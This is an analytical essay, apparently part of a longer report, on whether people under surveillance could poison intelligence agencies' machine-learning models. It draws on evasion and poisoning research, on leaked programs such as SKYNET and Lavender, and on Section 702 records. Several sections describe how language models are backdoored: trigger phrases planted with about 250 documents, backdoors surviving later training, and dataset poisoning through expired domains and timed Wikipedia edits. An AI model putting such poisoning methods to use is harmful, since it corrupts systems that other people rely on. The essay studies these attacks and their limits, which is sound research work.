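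RAND tried two ways of keeping the attacker ignorant, and both reduced accuracy. The first was to divide the training data among three models, use one, and replace it with another if an enemy stole it. Each model learned from only a third of the data, and its accuracy under attack by someone who knew nothing about it was 10–12%, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all the data. The second was to scramble the pixels in a secret way before they reached the model. This made attacks much less effective however much the attacker knew, but it lowered the model's accuracy by 20%.

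The experiment closest to interception concerned speaker identification, in which a model recognises a known person's voice. With recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers, the model named the right person 82% of the time on average. The researchers then altered the recordings in four ways:

| Change to the recording | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Sophisticated attack | 70% |
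| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

The sophisticated attack adds a faint noise that listeners don't notice, calculated from a model's inner workings. The other three changes require no knowledge of the model. Lowering the sampling rate means recording the sound at fewer points per second, and a 10% reduction significantly hurt accuracy without any audible difference.

The comparison is a little unfair to the sophisticated attack, because its inventors designed it to fool programs that transcribe speech rather than recognise voices. But the researchers also gave it an advantage that no caller would have by inserting the noise directly into the digital file. When they sent recordings over a radio, both altered and unaltered clips arrived with too much static for the transcription program to work properly.

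The agency could also adapt to the crude changes. Zhang and colleagues suggest training the model on recordings at many sampling rates, or reducing every recording to the lowest rate before analysis. They also found that recordings with static, reduced volume or a lower sampling rate formed separate groups on a simple statistical plot, so an agency with a large archive could learn to spot the tampering.

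Even a fully informed attacker had limited success in the field. The RAND team designed colourful patches to stop three vehicle-detection models from recognising a Jeep. The patches reduced detection to nearly zero when the team added them digitally to the pictures. The team then printed the patches, attached them to a real Jeep and filmed it from a drone in the desert. The printed patches worked only when the drone was below about 100 feet, because the camera could not make out the pattern from higher up.

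In simulated radar images, small reflectors placed on vehicles cut a model's detection score from 57 to 32. The researchers then retrained the model on images that included the reflectors, and the score rose to 56.

All of these experiments tested evasion, so they don't measure how much a poisoner loses by not knowing the model. Some of the lessons probably carry over. Compression, background noise and a bad line would spoil a finely calculated false example, as height spoiled the patches. A habit such as calling at night would be affected less because it doesn't depend on fine detail.

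The radar result doesn't apply so easily to poisoning. Retraining defeated the evader because the new examples were labeled correctly, and a poisoner hopes his own won't be.

### Poison made for the wrong model

Direct tests of poisoning had already given reason for doubt. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues repeated four well-known attacks on image classifiers. Under conditions close to the original ones, the attacks succeeded between 69% and 92% of the time. The researchers then changed one condition at a time.

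When the real network had a different design from the one the attacker had prepared for, the success rate fell from 92% to 4% for one attack, from 88% to 16% for another and from 69% to 2% for a third. The fourth attack stayed at 86% because its inventors had already tested it on a different network. But routine training practices, such as randomly flipping and cropping the pictures, cut its success rate to 1%, even if the model's owner didn't suspect an attack.

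The poison was also fitted closely to one picture. When the researchers showed the model a mirror image of the picture the attacker wanted misread, the first attack's success rate fell from 92% to 7% and the second's from 88% to 40%. A courier has a similar problem. He can't know exactly what his phone record will look like in six months, so he needs poison that covers a range of future journeys.

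An attacker who doesn't know a network's design can partly compensate by preparing the poison on several surrogate networks of different designs. Schwarzschild and colleagues let one attack alter 250 of 2,500 training pictures. Poison prepared on a single surrogate worked on unfamiliar networks 17% of the time, but using several surrogates raised that to 69%. With 50 poisoned pictures, using several surrogates raised the success rate only from 7% to about 20%. In these tests, the attacker achieved a high success rate only by supplying a tenth of the training data.

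The results of these tests and the Android test seem to conflict on how well keeping an algorithm secret protects a model, probably because the attacks were of different kinds. The image attacks made tiny changes to individual pixels, calculated for one network, while the Android attack added recognisable features that any learning method might pick up. Couriers who change their habits are doing something more like the Android attack, so an agency shouldn't expect their efforts to fail as dramatically as the image attacks did.

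### When the collector publishes its timetable

In all the poisoning tests so far, the researchers put the false examples into the training data themselves. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could do this. They found two ways, both of which depended on information that the dataset owners had published.

The first concerned collections of pictures that are too large to distribute. The owner publishes a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures. Some of the addresses are on domains whose registration has lapsed, so anyone can buy those domains and replace the pictures. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01%, or some 40,000, of the pictures in a collection of about 400 million. When they simulated the attack on their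 own copy, replacing 1,000 pictures made a model misread a chosen picture 60% of the time. The attacker couldn't alter the captions, but he could read them before deciding which domains to buy.

He didn't need to know when anyone would download the collection, because he would control the address whenever they did. In this respect he was like a surveillance target whose messages stay in the agency's store for years.

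The second method relied on timing edits to Wikipedia. Many training sets use official copies of the encyclopedia, and the English edition was copied on the 1st and 20th of each month. Wikipedia published the starting time, and the copying program went through the articles in the same order and at nearly the same speed each time, so Carlini and colleagues could predict to within about 30 minutes when it would reach most articles. Volunteers undid much vandalism within minutes, but about a third of their corrections took more than an hour. Without making any edits themselves, the researchers conservatively estimated that a vandal who timed his edits well could get false text into the official copies of 6.5% of the articles he tried.

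The proposed defences mostly deny the attacker this knowledge. Carlini and colleagues estimate that Wikipedia could protect 89.5% of its articles by copying them in random order over 24 hours. If it held each copy for a day and applied its editors' corrections before release, the share of vandalism caught would rise from 50% to 90%. An intelligence agency already has the first kind of protection because it doesn't publish a timetable. It also doesn't publish a list of sources, which both attacks required.

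The owner of a lapsed website can also see when someone requests material from it, whereas a surveillance target, such as a courier who stages a call, gets no record of collection. Carlini and colleagues bought some of these sites, served no pictures from them and recorded who asked for one. From the pattern of requests, they could identify more than 800 downloads of the image collections over six months, each of which they could have poisoned.

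### A fixed number of documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that an attacker needs a roughly fixed number of poisoned samples, rather than a fixed percentage of the training text. Most researchers had previously assumed a percentage, which would make large language models hard to poison because even 0.1% of their training text is an enormous amount of writing. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research.

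The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained a trigger, a phrase that activates a backdoor, followed by gibberish. They wanted the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and to write normally otherwise.

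The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 on every size of model, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later, shorter stage of training in which developers teach a model how to behave. They taught a model to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

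The result fits the formula that Hardt and colleagues derived for groups, in which success is harder when more of the ordinary data already contains the group's signal ($\xi$). Nobody else writes an invented trigger phrase, so $\xi$ is zero, and under the formula even a tiny group can succeed. The experiments show that the phrase must still appear a few hundred times in a real model's training data. For couriers who want the model to ignore night calls, their share of the data still matters, because thousands of other people call at night.

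The finding means that, at least for simple backdoors like these in language models, the poisoner doesn't need to know how much text the agency holds, how large its model is, or when in training the model will process his documents. Souly and colleagues tested the last point on copies of another model that were about a quarter, half and almost all of the way through training, and the same small amount of poisoned text worked on each.

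The attacker still needs to know whether the agency collects messages from the channel he writes on, keeps them and trains a language model on them. The 250 documents must reach the training set intact, so he would have to send about 830 if the agency kept a random 30% of such messages. Transcription and translation add another risk, because software may transcribe an invented phrase in a phone call as a different phrase, or as several different ones.

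The behaviour in these tests was also very simple. A courier would want the model to summarise his call as dull family business, whereas a model that produces gibberish when he says a certain phrase would draw an analyst's attention to him. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour takes more documents. In the fine-tuning test, the attacker wrote both the request and the model's answer. Writing the answer amounts to writing the label, which the agency would do itself.

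### Whether poison survives retraining

An agency can retrain by building a new model from all the data it holds, which reuses any stored poison each time. It can instead train its existing model further on newer data. The poison's effect then has to survive in the weights while the model learns from clean data. Most of the recent experiments concern this second case.

Souly and colleagues found that fine-tuning on clean data weakens a backdoor much more than continuing the model's original training on clean text does. With continued training, the backdoor weakened slowly, and poison from 5 of about 143,000 training batches was still partly effective at the end of the run. After a model had learned a backdoor at the start of fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples reduced the backdoor's success almost to zero.

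They didn't test the full sequence of training that turns a raw language model into a working assistant, and they described earlier findings on it as inconclusive. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes one of those earlier studies, in which a gibberish backdoor survived that sequence with only 0.001% of the original training data poisoned.

In October 2026, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reported a more demanding test, which trained models of different sizes all the way from raw text to agents that carry out commands on a computer. Poison made up 0.1% of the text in the first stage, and all the later training was clean. With one design of poison, the backdoor survived in models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights, but with another it was much weaker.

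After the first stage, the poisoned models scored within one percentage point of clean ones on general tests, so an agency that checked only overall ability wouldn't have noticed the poisoning. But the researchers had to train the models to learn which designs survived, and a poisoner who can't inspect the finished model has no way to find out.

Other recent methods make backdoors last longer by giving the attacker more access. The attack in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) is meant to survive rounds of clean training that the attacker can neither control nor predict, a constraint surveillance targets seem to share. But the attacker plants the backdoor before the model's release and chooses the trigger by calculating how the model's weights will respond to it. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) describes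 another method, which strengthens a backdoor by adjusting the poisoned model itself. Someone who can only make phone calls can't use either method. A state that had broken into a contractor's network might be able to, but it would then be tampering with the model as well as its data.

Poison can also pass from one model to another through distillation, the common practice of training a new model to imitate an older one. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) reports that a new image classifier can pick up a backdoor this way even when all the pictures used for the imitation are clean. The transfer doesn't always happen, and depends on whether those pictures include the pattern the backdoor relies on. The attacker in this study changed labels, which couriers can't do.

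The danger for an agency is that engineers might use an old model's answers as labels for a new one, passing on the old model's mistakes.

None of these experiments repeatedly retrained a metadata classifier on a changing store of intercepts. The language-model results suggest that a few months of clean data wouldn't reliably remove poison from a model that the agency updates without rebuilding. They are weaker evidence about a small courier model that engineers rebuild every quarter, where the poison's lifetime depends mainly on how long the agency keeps and uses the calls.

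### What the laboratories supplied

The experimenters gave their attackers most of what a surveillance target lacks. Five probabilities make up the couriers' chance of success, and the experiments mostly measure the last, the poison's effect on the model. The invented value for that probability was 0.4. Replacing it with 0.74, the success rate of the fully informed poisoner in the photograph test, raises the couriers' overall chance from 3.4% to about 6%.

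Most experiments assumed that the attacker's data would be selected for training. To estimate how much of a dataset one outsider could supply, Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for ten common objects and counted how many of the first 100 results for each came from the same website. The most frequent source supplied between 5 and 14, depending on the object. Anyone can repeat that search before deciding where to publish a picture, but a courier under surveillance can't search the agency's holdings for his own calls.

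Labels were visible or predictable too. The attacker in Suciu and colleagues' paper started with apps already classed as harmless, and the one in Carlini and colleagues' paper could read the published captions. The image attackers kept their changes small so that a picture of a frog would still be labeled "frog". If an attempt backfires because the attacker is wrong about the label, the success rates in these papers generally treat it as an ordinary failure and don't measure the harm to him.

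The lack of feedback may be the most serious omission. The Android poisoner who knew a fifth of the features would have seen his attack succeed on the surrogate 79% of the time, and he couldn't have learned from his own computer that the true rate was 5%. Souly and colleagues examined the models they had poisoned and so found that 100 documents were too few and 250 were enough. A group that sent 100 messages to an agency would see no effect and couldn't tell whether it had sent too few, used the wrong channel or chosen an agency that trains no such model.

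An agency could measure some of the missing probabilities itself. It could ask a team with no inside knowledge to stage calls on ordinary phones, then check how many its systems collected, how it labelled them and whether the next model changed. Zhang and colleagues recommend that the US Defense Department measure how often evasion succeeds against the models it uses, because results from a small photograph classifier may not apply to them.

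## Leaked documents: what they reveal about channels, models and retraining

Much of what outsiders know about real intelligence models comes from leaks. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists many secret files. Two of them concern SKYNET, a program that searched for al-Qaeda's couriers in Pakistan by studying how people used their phones. SKYNET was so similar to the invented courier model that its real figures can replace some of the invented ones.

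### How SKYNET looked for couriers

The NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), a slide presentation from June 2012, describes how analysts started with a few phones that they believed couriers for al-Qaeda's leaders were using, then searched for other phones whose owners behaved similarly. Because the analysts searched for similar behavior rather than tracing calls outward from known suspects, a courier couldn't escape the search merely by never calling a suspect.

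The channel was Pakistan's mobile phone networks. In a second presentation, the NSA reported that it was acquiring call records in bulk from major Pakistani phone companies, but did not name the companies or explain whether they cooperated. The analysts scored about 55 million selectors that had appeared in Pakistan but never outside Pakistan and Afghanistan.

The courier model used 80 features drawn from each phone's metadata to describe its calls and travel. Couriers' phones, for example, connected to more masts than a typical Pakistani phone. SKYNET, the wider program that included this model, also flagged phones that only received calls or were often switched off, frequent changes of SIM card or handset, overnight trips, and pairs of people travelling together. Some of these behaviours are precautions against surveillance. Human analysts reviewed the resulting travel reports.

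The analysts had seven known couriers to test their models with. They held back one courier at a time, trained a model on the other six, and checked whether it could pick out the missing one from among 100,000 randomly chosen phone selectors. They assumed that none of these selectors belonged to a courier.

They first averaged the known couriers' features and looked for phones close to that average. This model performed badly, so they tried a random forest, then gave it more examples of couriers. To find these, they searched the NSA's intelligence reports for the word "courier" and the code of one NSA office, discarded any numbers that weren't mobile phones, and kept those with travel patterns they considered interesting.

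The table gives each model's false alarm rate at the setting where it missed half the couriers. The last column shows how many false alarms that rate would produce across all 55 million selectors.

| Model | False alarm rate | False alarms among 55 million |
|---|---|---|
| Average of known couriers, outgoing features only | 43% | 24 million |
| Average of known couriers, all features | 20% | 11 million |
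| Random forest, known couriers | 0.18% | 99,000 |
| Random forest, known couriers and numbers from reports | 0.008% | 4,400 |

Both random forests used only the "outgoing" features, which presumably describe the calls a phone makes and the messages it sends. If so, the models relied on behaviour that a phone's owner largely controls, such as whom he calls, rather than on the calls he receives.

The analysts also ran the last model on all 55 million selectors. The NSA was already monitoring 6 of the 100 highest-scoring selectors and 21 of the top 500, whereas random selection would have included about 0.13 and 0.64. The analysts took this as a sign that they were on the right track. They could not tell how many of the other 94 in the top 100 belonged to couriers and how many to people who travelled a lot.

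### The dispute over SKYNET

Patrick Ball, a statistician who directs research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, called the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic", according to Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people*. He told SC Magazine that the NSA's training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and that its validation was inadequate. He did not object to random forests.

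The figures support much of this criticism. With only seven couriers, each one missed adds 14 percentage points to the miss rate. A setting that misses half of the seven could plausibly miss between about 15% and 85% of all couriers. That range assumes the seven are a fair sample, but they may have belonged to one network and travelled the same roads. If so, a model could find the seventh from the other six and still miss a courier who worked elsewhere.

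The strongest evidence for the model is its run on all 55 million selectors, which put six monitored phones in the top 100, about 46 times what chance would produce. But analysts had chosen some training examples partly for their travel patterns, and may have chosen phones to monitor for the same reason, so the model may have learned to reproduce the analysts' existing suspicions.

The best-known result concerned Ahmad Zaidan, a journalist at Al Jazeera. The highest-scoring selector that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore was probably his, and the analysts' slide described him as a member of al-Qaeda. Zaidan denies any association with the group. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden and often met people with connections to terrorists, so his phone moved as a courier's might, and the travel pattern the model detected could not distinguish a reporter from a courier.

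The presentations don't establish that SKYNET chose people for drone strikes, although some critics concluded that it had. The analysts called their results preliminary, and an agency that finds a courier usually has good reason to follow him rather than kill him, since he may lead the agency to his superiors. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* considers it much more likely that commanders used such analysis as one of several sources.

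Zaidan sued the US government after reading about himself in the slides. A judge in the US District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed his claim in *Zaidan v. Trump* in 2018. The judge accepted for the sake of argument that Zaidan was on a SKYNET list but found no "evidence of fact or logic" that everyone on it was also on a list of people to kill. The ruling decided only whether his complaint could go ahead, so it didn't settle how the government used the program.

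Zaidan is a rare example of someone who got feedback from an intelligence model. He learned his rank three years after analysts recorded it, and he still couldn't find out what the government had done with it.

### What 1,000 phones could have done to SKYNET

The slides revealed where the NSA got its innocent examples, which was the secret most worth protecting in the five-stage calculation. The agency drew phones at random and assumed their users were innocent, so it automatically labeled any courier whose phone it drew "not a courier".

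This knowledge would not have helped a poisoner much. Each phone had a chance of only 1 in 550 of coming up. If an armed group had persuaded the owners of 1,000 phones to imitate its couriers, the expected number in the sample would have been

$$1{,}000 \times \frac{100{,}000}{55{,}000{,}000} \approx 1.8$$

The group would have had an 84% chance of getting at least one phone into the sample, but it wouldn't have known which. It would have needed about 550,000 phones to supply even 1% of the innocent examples. A government that controlled a phone company might have done that by inventing call records, but an armed group could not.

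Two phones among 100,000 would not change the model's overall pattern of normal use, but they might still matter because the other class had only seven couriers. If both phones closely imitated one courier, the model would have two "innocent" examples of his habits and only one "courier" example, so phones like his might get a slightly lower score. The analysts listed only the top 500 phones out of 55 million, so a small drop could be enough to take a phone off the list. This argument is based on how random forests work, and the slides include no measurements that test it.

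The couriers themselves had more weight in the training data because each of the seven made up 14% of the positive class. The first model used a simple average, so if one courier's phone had used 70 fewer masts, the average would have fallen by 10. Phone numbers taken from reports later diluted each courier's influence, though the NSA didn't disclose how many it added.

But the couriers didn't know which of them the NSA had labelled, and a labelled courier's change of habits could have backfired, as in the taxi-driver example. If a network had 50 couriers and the NSA had identified seven, a courier picked at random would have had a 14% chance of being in the training data as a courier and about a 0.16% chance of being there as an innocent person. In the other 86% of cases, the model would have learned nothing from his phone. If his new habits did reach the model, they were about 90 times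 as likely to be labelled as a courier's as they were to be labelled as an innocent person's.

The extra labels came from reports that people had written, which gave targets another way to poison the model. An informer who named the wrong man as a courier could have put an innocent traveller's phone in the positive class. This traditional deception would have had a lasting effect on the model and required no knowledge of random forests.

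### GCHQ's problem book

In 2016 the website Boing Boing published a file from Snowden's collection, GCHQ's *What's the worst that could happen?* (2016). The file is named after a short checklist of operational risks at the front, but most of it is a 96-page "problem book" that GCHQ wrote in September 2011 to introduce its data to mathematicians at the Heilbronn Institute, a British research centre.

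The problem book contains figures that the Intelligence and Security Committee later left blank or described only in general terms. GCHQ was collecting from about 200 high-capacity internet links. It had access to many more, surveyed each in turn for 15 minutes, and changed which links it collected from to suit operational needs. Technical faults often interrupted collection, sometimes for long periods. GCHQ therefore warned its own researchers to be careful when making assumptions about how traffic from a particular place changed over time. An outsider who noticed such changes would have had even less idea what they meant.

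GCHQ generally processed content only when it had a good reason, such as a match with a selector, but it usually kept metadata without any selection ("we pull everything we see"). The search for content would therefore have missed a courier's new phone, but GCHQ would still have collected the phone's metadata if its traffic crossed one of the 200 links. The five-stage calculation used an invented chance of 0.3 that selection would keep a batch of staged calls. Changing that to 1 would raise the couriers' overall chance from 3.4% to about 11%.

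Staged calls could also have drawn GCHQ's attention. According to the problem book, its analysts looked for groups of phones that called only one another, because people who buy separate phones for secret conversations tend to create this pattern. Friends who staged calls on a new set of phones would have created it too. GCHQ told the mathematicians to treat its knowledge of such habits as particularly sensitive.

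Supervised learning, which trains a model on labelled examples, had had "surprisingly little impact" at GCHQ because reliably labelled examples were so hard to produce. Over the previous ten years, researchers had built classifiers to detect things such as spam, payphones, drug smugglers and messages hidden in pictures, but GCHQ had put few of them into operation. A surveillance target who poisoned a GCHQ classifier in 2011 would therefore probably have damaged a research project rather than a system in operational use.

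One solution GCHQ wanted to explore was to train a model on metadata but take the labels from content, which was available for only a small fraction of communications. This would give couriers some influence over their own labels. The model would learn from the courier's journeys, but his remark about late bread might determine whether they were labelled as the journeys of a courier or of a shopkeeper's friend. For this to work, he would have to be right that a person or program would judge his phone by that call.

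Some of the labelled datasets were small. The spam dataset had 1,809 examples, so 18 planted messages would have made up about 1% of it. The dataset for classifying types of internet traffic had almost 800,000 examples, which GCHQ had labelled automatically using signatures in the content. Attackers who knew those signatures might have been able to predict how their traffic would be labelled, as malware authors can with their samples, but they would have had to discover the secret signatures too.

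GCHQ also explained that its analysts might follow up a list of three leads if one was probably of interest, but that a list of 300 with five good ones was of little use. A poisoner could therefore get analysts to abandon a model by lengthening its list of suspects, even if the model were still useful in a mathematical sense.

On retraining, the authors wrote that communications change over time and that any algorithm "must be periodically retrained". They gave no interval, but mentioned that the research clusters typically held the last six months of metadata. If GCHQ had retrained a model every three months on everything in that store, each record would have been available for about two rounds. If it had retrained once a year, a record from a random day would have had a 50% chance of being in the store at retraining, so knowing the date could at best have doubled the poisoner's chances.

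### Lavender

The next two disclosures came mainly from people who talked to journalists. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call published six Israeli intelligence officers' accounts of Lavender, a system the army used in Gaza to identify suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Four of the officers said that Lavender had listed as many as 37,000 men early in the war, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

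Lavender learned the characteristics of known members from their data and searched for the same characteristics in the general population. IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets* reports that it gave each person a rating from 1 to 100. SKYNET used the same approach, but the NSA's slides described an experiment, while the officers said the army was using Lavender in a war.

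According to Longreads' (2024) summary of the report, officers approved Lavender's choices even though they knew it made what they regarded as errors in about 10% of cases. If that rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 men were there by mistake. One source said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to check that he was male. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the army disputed this account and said that the system's output was only advisory and that people made the key decisions.

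If officers accepted Lavender's ratings almost automatically, a surveillance target who changed their rating would have had a more direct effect than in SKYNET, where several kinds of evidence might stand between a false score and any action. None of the accounts establishes whether the army also used officers' approvals as new training labels. If it did, a mistaken rating could have become a training example after 20 seconds of review.

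Part of this was public before the leaks. Yuval Abraham, the journalist who wrote the report, confirmed that the commander of Unit 8200 wrote a book published in English in 2021 under a pen name. In it, the commander argued for a machine that would process huge amounts of data and produce thousands of potential targets. The book's examples of suspicious features included changing phones every few months, a habit that SKYNET had also flagged ten years earlier.

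### A language model with 100 billion words

In March 2025, +972 Magazine and other outlets reported that Unit 8200 had been building a large language model from about 100 billion words of Arabic, some of them from intercepted conversations. An officer had already described the project at a public conference, so a surveillance target in the audience could have learned of it without a leak.

The basic training of a language model needs no labels and can use far more of what people say than SKYNET did, so a group can contribute to it much more easily. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, so a million words take about 111 hours of conversation, which the owners of 1,000 phones could produce in less than seven minutes each. If they had tried to influence SKYNET instead, only about two of their phones would have entered the training data.

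A million words would still be only 0.001% of the corpus. That share is too small to change how the model handles ordinary Arabic, but it doesn't rule out a narrow effect. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant a simple backdoor, regardless of the model's size, if the documents reached the training set intact.

Unit 8200 was already training the model in the second half of 2024, so words that a group planted after reading about it in March 2025 could only be used to train a later version. The reporting did not indicate whether or when Unit 8200 would train one.

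### How much each leak gave away

The table shows whether each of the four disclosures reveals what a poisoner would need to know. "Partly" means a reader could learn the general kind of thing involved, but not enough to predict what would happen to a particular phone or message.

| | SKYNET | GCHQ problem book | Lavender | Unit 8200 language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Channel** | Mostly: records from major Pakistani phone companies | Partly: about 200 links, without a list | Partly: surveillance of people in Gaza | Partly: intercepted Palestinian conversations |
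| **Features** | Partly: several of the 80 | Partly: general types | Partly: a few examples | Yes: the words themselves |
| **Algorithm** | Yes: random forest | Partly: often random forests | No: only that it learns and rates | Partly: a large language model |
| **Labels** | Mostly: the sources, but not the phones | Partly: the problems and some sources | Partly: known members of two groups | Not needed for basic training |
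| **Retraining dates** | No | No: only that models need it | No | No |
| **In use when the leak appeared** | Unknown | Unknown; few classifiers were in use when GCHQ wrote it | Apparently | Unknown; recently in training |

The leaks reveal most about algorithms and general methods, which the theory and the Android experiment both suggest are among the less valuable secrets. They reveal less about individual labels and nothing about retraining dates. No leak included a model's weights or a list of the people in its training data, so none would have let a surveillance target test a false example before using it.

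The disclosures that gave surveillance targets more detail were also older when they were published. The Intercept published the SKYNET slides 35 months after their date, and Boing Boing published the problem book after more than four years. The accounts of Lavender appeared about six months into the war, but the officers who gave them to journalists left out most of the technical detail.

### How quickly the information goes out of date

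A leak about a model may soon be useless because the agency has replaced the model. The SKYNET slides show how fast this can happen. Within one presentation, the analysts moved from a model based on the average of seven couriers to a random forest, and then to a random forest trained with additional labels. If the NSA had then retrained the model every three months, it would have done so about 11 times before the public saw the slides.

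The surrounding methods appear to have changed more slowly. GCHQ's researchers had used random forests for several tasks by 2011, the NSA had adopted them very early, and its analysts chose one again for SKYNET in 2012. Lavender used the same approach of learning from known members and rating everyone else. Interest in people who keep changing phones also lasted, although the examples come from different countries and can't prove that any one agency didn't change.

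An agency's general methods of collection change more slowly than the specific links it collects from. GCHQ had been building up its collection from high-capacity links since about 2008, but it could switch between those links whenever its priorities changed. A leaked fact such as "the NSA obtains Pakistani call records in bulk" may therefore remain true for a long time, while a leaked list of links could be wrong within weeks.

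Labels may stay in use longer than the models trained on them. GCHQ found reliable labels so hard to obtain that its engineers had good reason to reuse old ones. The NSA had only seven known couriers at first, and discarding those examples each time it retrained would have been wasteful. If an agency keeps using the same people as examples, a group that learned their names could use that information for years. None of these leaks included such names.

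Rapid model changes are less of a problem for a poisoner than for someone attempting evasion. A courier who wants to evade a model tomorrow needs to know how it works now. A poisoner wants to influence a future version, so the details of the current weights are of little use to him. He needs to know what will stay the same, such as the channel, the broad features and the source of the labels, and this information stays accurate longest after a leak.

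The poisoner also has to assume that the agency will keep using the same methods after the leak, which is far from certain. According to GCHQ's checklist, exposing a technique can lead to the loss of a capability, and an agency whose labelling methods have leaked can change them before the next round of training. The people it watches may also change their habits, as some did after Snowden's disclosures, which would give the agency another reason to retrain. The SKYNET slides would have been most useful to a poisoner in 2012, when the NSA was still choosing its training data, but no outsider had seen them then.

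## Public records and intrusions: other routes to the same knowledge

The Snowden files reached the public years after the NSA and GCHQ wrote them. Governments also publish a lot about surveillance, usually because a law or court requires it. An armed group can read these records for free, and most of what they reveal concerns channels.

### The American record on Section 702

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection continues. The law's transition rules keep existing court orders in force until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). A secret court reviews the program every year. On 17 March 2026, it approved the latest certifications, which set out what the agencies may collect, so the Brennan Center, an advocacy group, calculates that collection can continue until March 2027. In mid-November, Congress had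 still not settled whether to restore the law through the annual defense bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Anyone under surveillance can therefore know when a major American collection program may shrink. If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a separate court order for each person it targets for this kind of collection.

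The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) reports that the program targeted 349,823 people and groups in 2025, 20% more than in 2024. Nearly eight billion people live outside the United States, so one of them picked at random has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being a target. The couriers are much more likely to be targets, because counterterrorism is one of the program's four approved subjects. The others are foreign governments, weapons of mass destruction and, since April 2025, the drug trade.

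Officials must write a factual justification for every selector, so a phone that nobody has linked to the group is unlikely to be a selector. The program would collect its calls only if its owner spoke to someone on the list. The couriers' best chance of poisoning a model was to have their calls collected without being suspected, and people who talk to a target are in roughly that position. But an agency that looks for couriers may well treat contact with a target as evidence against them.

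The NSA's *Minimization Procedures Used by the National Security Agency* (2024), its rules for handling this material, are more specific about channels. They list collection from internet providers with the FBI's help, collection by telephone number, and "upstream" collection, which takes internet traffic in transit. Censors have blacked out a further method. A target can learn from this that the NSA uses at least four channels, but not whether the redacted one collects the target's own messages.

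The rules also give the retention period. The NSA may keep raw material for five years after the certification that authorised its collection expires, and longer if the agency decides an item is worth keeping. Since a certification lasts up to a year, an ordinary message can be kept for between five and six years. If the 2026 rules match those of 2024, an email collected in December 2026 could remain until March 2032. Because messages are kept for so long, knowing the exact retraining date is of almost no use to a poisoner.

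Two technical clauses are relevant to training. One exempts from the normal limits whatever is necessary to "create, test" or maintain NSA systems that process Section 702 material. Government lawyers could read this as covering the training of a model, perhaps even on messages past their deletion date, although staff are instructed to depart from those limits as little as possible. Under the other clause, a machine that identifies, labels or organises raw material is only processing it, provided that no person inspects the result and no program uses it for intelligence analysis. An outsider can conclude that software may label intercepts before an analyst reads them, but not whether those labels end up in a training set.

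Even a court's criticism of the agencies reveals little. The judge who renewed the program in March 2026 objected to filtering tools that the FBI, the NSA and other agencies use on raw data, according to Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026). The American Prospect (2026), citing talking points that the New York Times had obtained, reported that the court ordered the agencies to re-engineer the tools to comply with the rules on searching for Americans' information. A surveillance target who read these reports would learn that the tools were due to change in 2026, but not whether the change affected the data used for any model.

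Official releases are at least quicker than leaks. The SKYNET slides became public after 35 months, whereas ODNI (2025) released the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's opinion of 18 March 2025 after 178 days. However, the subject of each certification is redacted in the court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025), even though ODNI lists those subjects in its statistics. The following year's opinion was still secret in early December 2026, more than eight months after the ruling.

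Targets can also learn from the public record what a provider can't hand over. It can't supply end-to-end encrypted messages in readable form, because it doesn't have the key. If the couriers put a false story into an encrypted chat, the NSA would get only account details and connection records by this route. The agency wouldn't see the story unless it could read the chat another way, such as by hacking one of the phones.

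### British datasets and a Chinese police app

British law reveals a possible source of the examples labelled "innocent", which matter most to a poisoner. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 allows the intelligence agencies to hold bulk personal datasets, such as travel records or telephone directories. The Act defines these as datasets in which most of the people are of no interest to the agencies and unlikely to become so, which would suit an engineer who needed many examples of people who are not couriers.

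Lord Anderson, who independently reviewed the Act for the government in 2023, recorded that the agencies wanted easier use of some datasets partly so that they could train machine-learning models. In 2024 Parliament passed a lighter regime for data in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy, mostly material that is already public, such as an online encyclopedia. Surveillance targets can write public material without waiting for GCHQ to intercept their communications, as Carlini and colleagues showed for Wikipedia. But the agencies don't publish a list of the datasets they hold, and a model is more likely to learn English from an encyclopedia than to learn from it which people are couriers.

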